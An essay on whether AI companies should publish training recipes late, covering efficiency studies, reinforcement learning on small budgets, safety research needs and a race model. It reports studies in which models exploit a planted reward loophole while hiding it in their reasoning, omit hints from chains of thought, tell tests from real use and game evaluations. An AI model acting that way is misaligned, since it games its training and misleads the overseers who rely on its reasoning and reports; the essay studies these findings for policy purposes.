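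Gundlach and colleagues then compared two architectures at different sizes. An LSTM, the standard network for language before 2017, reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer, the basis of nearly all current language models, can look back at every earlier word directly. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimate that the move to early transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and the changes that work equally well at any scale added a factor of only 2.6.

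Together these factors come to about 3,360. The two changes whose value grows with compute account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. A widely quoted earlier estimate of total progress from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold. For a developer using 10<sup>16</sup> operations, Gundlach and colleagues think progress may have been only about 20-fold, less than the gain from a decade of better chips.

The researchers extrapolated their 2023 estimate a long way from tiny models, and they acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Still, the two large changes accounted for most of the estimated gain when the researchers varied the key slope by 25%.

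A developer only slightly behind the publisher would lose little from scale dependence. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company's 2026 methods are about 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods at the new scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale, which is a third as large. A follower with a third of the leader's compute would therefore keep most of the gain. It might also benefit most from publication, because scale-dependent methods can look unimpressive in small-scale tests, as Gundlach and colleagues note. A company with enough compute for only one large training run could learn from a late paper which method to use.

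### Why small models improved so much

Both studies, from the same MIT research group, found that large budgets matter most at the frontier. But Mertens and colleagues found the largest efficiency gains among small models, while Gundlach and colleagues found that methods helped little at small budgets.

The most likely reason the two studies reached different results is that they measured different things. Mertens and colleagues looked at exam scores, which a developer can raise with better training data, fine-tuning or distillation. Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested changes to the network and measured how well it predicted text. They ran no experiments on data, and the period they studied ended just as small chatbots began to improve quickly. If this explanation is right, advice on choosing data, fine-tuning and distillation works well for developers with little compute. A new architecture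 may work poorly for them, and a minor technical fix works well but usually brings only a small improvement.

There is also evidence of large gains with little compute in text prediction itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Training time also falls when software keeps chips busier, even if the number of operations stays the same, and small developers benefit from this as much as large ones.

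Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the figure at 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025. In the LessWrong discussion of that post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that a few models trained inefficiently, such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, drove the result, because any later model that matched one of them with ordinary methods would look like a breakthrough in efficiency.

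The time one publication can save depends on the pace of ordinary progress. If progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, the 10-unit developer would need about 15 months to reach the 100-unit capability, but only 6 months if it had the fourfold method from the start, a saving of about 9 months. If the reduction is 60-fold each year, the method would save only about 4 months. Both estimates assume that the method's gain adds to ordinary progress. But ordinary progress consists partly of such publications, so the true savings would be smaller.

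The strongest challenge to Mertens's conclusion about the frontier came from Anthropic in December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That is about a fortieth of the compute that Mertens and colleagues attribute to GPT-4.5. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's compute had usually been too high. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for many closed models, although compute was still the largest factor when they excluded those models. If Kaplan is right about recent years, leading companies know more that is worth publishing than the regression suggests.

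### Reinforcement learning on a small budget

Reinforcement learning methods may also favour large or small compute budgets. The table applies the S-shaped curve from Khatri and colleagues to a model that starts at 31%, with a ceiling of 52%. It assumes, purely for illustration, that 100 units of compute produce half the total gain and that the steepness *B* is 1.

| Method | Pass rate with 25 units | Pass rate with 900 units |
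|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.2% | 49.9% |
| Twice as fast | 38.0% | 50.9% |
| Ceiling raised to 61% | 37.0% | 58.0% |

The small developer does slightly better with the faster method, while the large one gains far more from the method with the higher performance ceiling. Most popular adjustments mainly affect speed, which seems encouraging for small developers.

However, experiments suggest that a very small developer may not notice any gain from a published method. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several versions of GRPO on a model with a billion parameters, including one with separate upper and lower clipping limits. After 80 steps, their results differed no more than those of two runs of the same version with different random seeds. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes JustRL, in which nearly plain GRPO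 matched or beat elaborate procedures on two 1.5-billion-parameter models, using a fraction of the compute. Some standard additions made the results worse.

These results suggest that someone with a few chips needs the basic recipe much more than the improvements large companies have since made to it. They don't prove that those improvements are useless, since some may matter only in longer runs. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which used 60 steps on a 3-billion-parameter model, warns that larger models and longer training could change its results in either direction.

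A large developer's settings may also be wrong for a small one. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 chip-hours finding out how to divide a budget for reinforcement learning. They write the total number of answers that the model generates as

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

where *B<sub>p</sub>* is the number of problems in each step, *n* is the number of answers to each problem and *M* is the number of steps. With few answers per problem, a model improved quickly but soon levelled off. The best number rose with the budget until, in one set of runs, 2,048 answers did no better than 512.

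DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps, generating 16 answers to each of 32 problems at every step. A developer with enough compute to generate only 1% as many answers in total could train for 104 steps with the same settings. If it generated 4 answers per problem instead, it could train for 416 steps, which may be a better use of limited compute.

Copying a published method is riskier still because its effect can depend on how hard the training problems are for the model. Cheng and colleagues found that a penalty for drifting from the original model helped when problems were easy for that model but made training unstable when they were hard. Problems that were easy for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model may be hard for a 7-billion-parameter one, so the same penalty could help the larger model and harm the smaller one.

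A rule for choosing settings is therefore more useful to a small developer than the settings themselves. Cheng and colleagues found, for example, that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the number of answers in each step. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small experiments on two computer games to find rules that predicted good settings for runs with ten times the compute. Runs with a hundred times the compute needed a batch about six times as large in one game and about three times as large in the other. This difference suggests that one formula may not fit every task, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a rule for predicting good settings.

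Some practical advice is especially useful to developers who are short of resources. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that, for models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, training on the same problems up to 25 times worked almost as well as using new ones. A developer that can't collect 100,000 good problems could get by with far fewer. Larger models learned more from each problem, however, so small developers remain at some disadvantage.

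### A recipe added to someone else's model

Neither MIT study measured what happens when a company publishes a reasoning recipe. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data didn't cover the compute these models use while answering. With those models included, compute remained the most important factor at the frontier but explained less of the progress. Their estimate of shared progress also doesn't separate published methods from leaked ones or those that several companies found independently. Gundlach and colleagues studied only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and stopped at 2023.

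Judging by figures in Kaplan's article, OpenAI seems to have gained more by teaching a model to reason than by giving one a much larger pre-training run. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, but on a broad index of capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5, which had the larger pre-training run, predicted text considerably better than either but scored only 137.

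Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved capability as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. That gain would be just enough for the 10-unit developer to reach the 100-unit capability. Nobody has shown that the gain is equally large for small models, and DeepSeek's failures with its smaller models are a reason to doubt it.

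The worked example also leaves out the option of starting from a free model. R1's final training cost only about 5% as much as training its base model. If the same proportions applied to a capability that takes 100 units of compute, a developer with 10 units would have enough to run the reasoning stage twice, provided that somebody else had released a suitable base model. The developer would need the recipe but no improvement in efficiency.

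In a response to Anthropic's figures, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) describes a proposal called Plan A, which would let companies publish their algorithms because governments would monitor every group of chips large enough to use them. But if Anthropic can train leading models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including reinforcement learning, unmonitored groups of chips might soon be large enough, which weakens the argument that publication is safe as long as governments watch the largest computers. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models and that the most capable ones may have used more.

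Even 10<sup>26</sup> operations is far beyond a small developer. It would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed. A company that rented 50 of these chips for a year would get less than 1% of that. Counting only chip-hours, though, the same company could repeat R1's final training almost three times.

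## Is it better to publish late than not at all?

Publishing a training recipe late can still make it cheaper for some developers to build a capable model, so a company needs a benefit to weigh against that. The main benefits are safety research by outsiders, independent checks on the company's claims, and public knowledge of what training costs. Most of these require publishing only part of what the company knows, and often not the recipe.

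### What outside safety researchers need

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought gives the real reasons for its answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed its answer, R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time. Someone monitoring these models by reading their reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

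This test needed R1's raw chains of thought, which anyone could read, but not DeepSeek's learning rate or clip ratio. Outsiders couldn't have run it on o1, because OpenAI showed them only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Other research needs the weights. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, also from 2025, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues studied small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They found patterns in the networks' activity that went with particular habits, such as abandoning a line of reasoning and starting again. Strengthening or weakening a pattern made the habit more or less common. This required changing the network's activity while it ran, which a company's chat service doesn't allow.

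A training recipe matters most to researchers who want to know how training produces unwanted behavior. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on tasks with a planted loophole that earned a high reward for wrong answers. The model learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks its chain of thought mentioned using it less than 2% of the time. Anthropic could run this experiment because it already knew how to train reasoning models. A university group would need someone else's recipe, and since January 2025 it could have used DeepSeek's.

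If OpenAI now published o1's recipe as well, outsiders could test the narrower question of whether OpenAI's own training teaches models to hide such things. The answer would matter to the many people who use OpenAI's models. But OpenAI could run the experiment itself, or let an outside evaluator run it, and publish only the result.

Outsiders have more reason to want information about training as tests of finished models become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. According to the report, improvements also increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, a stage that OpenAI described only vaguely when it released gpt-oss. Twelve companies published or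 updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management is still voluntary, so companies largely decide what outsiders see.

### What *Nature*'s referees obtained

R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. The referees got DeepSeek to clarify technical details and the model's safety, and to describe it in less human terms, according to Scientific American. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said that unless companies share much of this process, it becomes "very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not".

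DeepSeek told the referees that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning, but it did not give them the training data. A journal could have collected that denial in private. Other labs' replications of R1 were better evidence than the denial, and those labs needed a public training recipe to carry them out.

Replication is probably the benefit that depends most on publishing details. If a company announces that its method raises a score by thirty points, outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from the method, the data, or a mistake in the test until they try the method themselves. They may also find mistakes that the company missed, as Oat-Zero's developers did with GRPO.

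Checks on safety practices are different because an evaluator can do them inside the company. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outsiders can't currently see what happens inside AI companies. It reports how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, and to give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

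None of this requires Anthropic to publish a recipe, but the public has to trust the evaluators, who may not be able to share their best evidence, as happened with METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

### What Anthropic revealed about the cost of training

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a curve showing how the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models had fallen since GPT-3.5. He proposed that labs agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. A lab would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

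Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's curve and said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had needed fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He gave no recipe, but outsiders could immediately use the figures to judge Pachocki's proposal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit based on loss alone would not have reflected that improvement. Kaplan also warned that such a limit could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might have its own safety problems.

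Figures like these can also show outsiders a change they would otherwise miss. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of capability did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

The compute figure matters for regulation too. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a company can advance the frontier with less compute, a threshold based on compute alone will miss some of the models lawmakers meant to cover.

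Even a single number can help competitors, though. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had guessed Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips. After Kaplan's statement, he lowered this to about 25,000. He also guessed that Anthropic had used a more precise number format, and less training text for the model's size, than he had assumed. A rival's engineers could make the same inferences, probably with better information. They would also learn that a leading model takes a smaller budget than many people thought, which might encourage them to look harder for efficient methods.

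Kaplan's claim is still far less helpful than the training method would be. Kaplan didn't say which models fell below the threshold or by how much, and outsiders can't check the claim. An audited total for each model would be more useful to the public without revealing the training method.

### Could complete sharing slow the race?

A more ambitious argument for openness is that companies would slow down if they couldn't keep their discoveries to themselves. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents a model in which this happens. Three equal labs go through a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a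 catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

In the scenario, moving more slowly reduces the danger because safety research has more time to accumulate. But delay costs a lab something, so it accepts another month only if the month removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff. The reduction that a racing lab requires is

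$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a lab values a reward that comes a month later. *κ* measures how strongly an early finish improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, so a lab insists on a reduction of about 8.3% for each month of delay. A rule that bound all three labs would make them accept a month that removed only 0.25%.

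The difference has two causes. A lab that speeds up takes part of the prize from its rivals, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from this. The lab also gets the full benefit of finishing earlier while counting only a third of the danger its speed adds.

If every lab instead publishes every discovery about capabilities immediately, all three work from the same knowledge and finish together, so none can improve its odds by hurrying. Extra research by one lab advances the whole industry and adds to the danger in the same proportion. Each lab therefore faces the same trade-off as the industry, and the required reduction falls to 0.25%.

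| Scenario | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, or complete and immediate sharing | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of *κ* so that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing on research. The model also holds each lab's safety spending fixed and leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way. A real company would have commercial reasons to improve its models even if it could never get ahead for long.

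The result depends on sharing being complete and immediate. Gan names three ways real releases fall short of this. A delay gives the publisher a head start, private research gives it a reason to speed up again, and foreign rivals can read the papers without being part of the arrangement.

Publishing only after being matched falls short in the first way by design, because a lab that plans to do this can still hope to profit from its lead. In this scenario, a lab that finishes six months ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 44% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together. The lab therefore has nearly as much reason to hurry as one that never publishes. A company that releases an old recipe while keeping its newest one secret falls short in the second way as well.

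Late publication might make the race worse in this model if it helped a fourth lab reach the frontier. Each lab would spend more on research because it would have more rivals to take the prize from, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 81%. The model probably exaggerates the danger from a single paper, because it gives every lab its own equal supply of chips, which a paper can't provide.

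People who want complete openness usually combine it with limits on the speed of AI development. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that, roughly, anyone could see what any AI researcher sees, including training code, and could run the same experiments. Governments that disliked a line of research could discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

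A late paper doesn't allow this, since the company has already finished the work. No treaty restrains its readers either. Another reply to backslashN suggested that even Plan A's delay could not last as long as its designers expected, because cheap training makes secret projects easier.

### The case for continued silence

A company can switch off a chatbot or limit who uses it, but it can't take back a published training method, because people will copy a popular paper within hours. If it withholds the method now, it can still publish next year. Waiting can therefore help a company that doesn't know how its rival caught up. In a few months the rival may publish its own method, or the rival's later models may show that it never had one as good.

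Publishing a paper without code gives only partial protection. Shevlane and Dafoe note that such a paper often prompts further work that makes the method easier to use. Developers who followed R1 released cleaned datasets and improved algorithms within about three months, and many later readers could start from these.

The company can also get many of the benefits without releasing the recipe.

| Benefit | What the company has to release |
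|---|---|
| Public knowledge of what training costs | Total computing for each model |
| Warning others about a failure in training | A description of the failure and how to detect it |
| Testing whether a chain of thought is honest | Raw chains of thought |
| Studying the network's internal activity | Weights, or supervised access to them |
| Finding out how reinforcement learning creates bad habits | Any realistic recipe, which need not be the company's own |
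| Confirming that the company's method works | The recipe, plus the data for an exact repetition |
| Credit for the researchers | The main idea and the date of the work |

Other items in this table can be riskier to publish than the recipe. Weaker developers gained more from R1's outputs and weights than from its method, and safety researchers often need these most too. A company may help imitators more by posting millions of raw chains of thought than by publishing its recipe.

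A company could give raw chains or weights to selected researchers instead. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how a University of Washington team did something like this with Grover, a model built to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it. The team published its code, but researchers at first had to request the larger version's weights by email. Several months later, the team released those weights to everyone. Selective access can allow more time before a full release, though it usually goes to people the company already trusts.

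### The reply from openness

If an open recipe of similar quality already exists, the company gains very little by waiting to publish its own. Other developers can use the open recipe and will keep improving it whatever the company does. The company's version might still contain a few useful settings, but they would probably add little to what is already public.

Secrecy also makes outsiders depend on what the company tells them. For example, customers couldn't see o1's raw chains of thought or the rules for rewarding them, so they had to take OpenAI's word that it had not trained the chains to look good.

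Shevlane and Dafoe discuss work by the legal scholar Peter Swire that helps to show when openness is useful. Publishing software code tends to help its defenders, because flaws are hard to hide for long and other programmers can help fix them. An army gains little by publishing the location of its land mines, since outsiders can teach it almost nothing about them. A training recipe resembles software in that readers can find its faults. But correcting a fault usually improves the recipe for everyone, including developers who take few precautions, so it doesn't favour defenders the way a software patch does.

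The reply is convincing when a good open recipe exists, but much less so when the only other company with the method is also keeping it secret. Publishing the recipe would then still help outsiders, but it would also help every developer that doesn't have it, so a company has good reason to look first at inspections, cost figures and reports of failures.

### Five checks before publishing

A publisher can work through these questions for each document it wants to release:

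1. **Who already has the method?** Equal test scores are not enough. Better evidence includes the rival's papers, its performance on new tests and signs of whether it relied on distillation.
2. **Is there an open recipe?** It should be about as good as the company's own, and other developers should know about it.
3. **What does this text add?** The company should compare it line by line with what is public, looking especially for settings nobody would think to try, failed experiments and hints about its newer methods.
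4. **Who could use the addition?** The answer should cover developers with enough chips to apply it now and those who could join a free base model to it.
5. **Which parts does the intended benefit require?** The company can leave out anything that the benefit doesn't need and that would help other developers.

DeepSeek's January 2026 revision of the R1 paper was clearly better than not publishing. It mostly made details from *Nature* easier to find, including settings that anyone repeating DeepSeek's work would need. This helped newcomers who would otherwise have read only the first version. Withholding the settings again would have protected nothing, because dozens of developers already had working methods of the same kind and DeepSeek's own recipe had been public for a year.

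The case for publishing was less clear in September 2025, when DeepSeek first disclosed its unusual clip ratio. Even then, many groups had working systems, and the referees had good reason to ask for details that would let others check the results.

A lab's only equal may be a rival that publishes nothing. The rival's scores match the lab's, but the lab can't tell whether the rival found the same method, found a more expensive one or trained on answers from the lab's model. Because there is no open recipe, publishing would add almost the whole method to public knowledge. In the invented example with four developers, publishing at this point saved the three without the method a combined 22 months.

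Suppose the lab wants to publish because it has discovered that its training teaches models to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating. Other labs need to know what the cheating looks like, roughly when in training it begins and how to catch it. They don't need the full problem set, the order of the training stages or the settings that made the model so capable. The lab could publish the warning, along with the total amount of computing the training used, and let outside evaluators repeat the experiment on the lab's computers.

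If the evaluators found that nobody could understand the problem without the reward rules, the lab would have a reason to publish those rules and keep the rest secret. It should also set a date to revisit the questions, because a third developer might post a comparable recipe in the meantime, which would remove most of the lab's reasons for secrecy.
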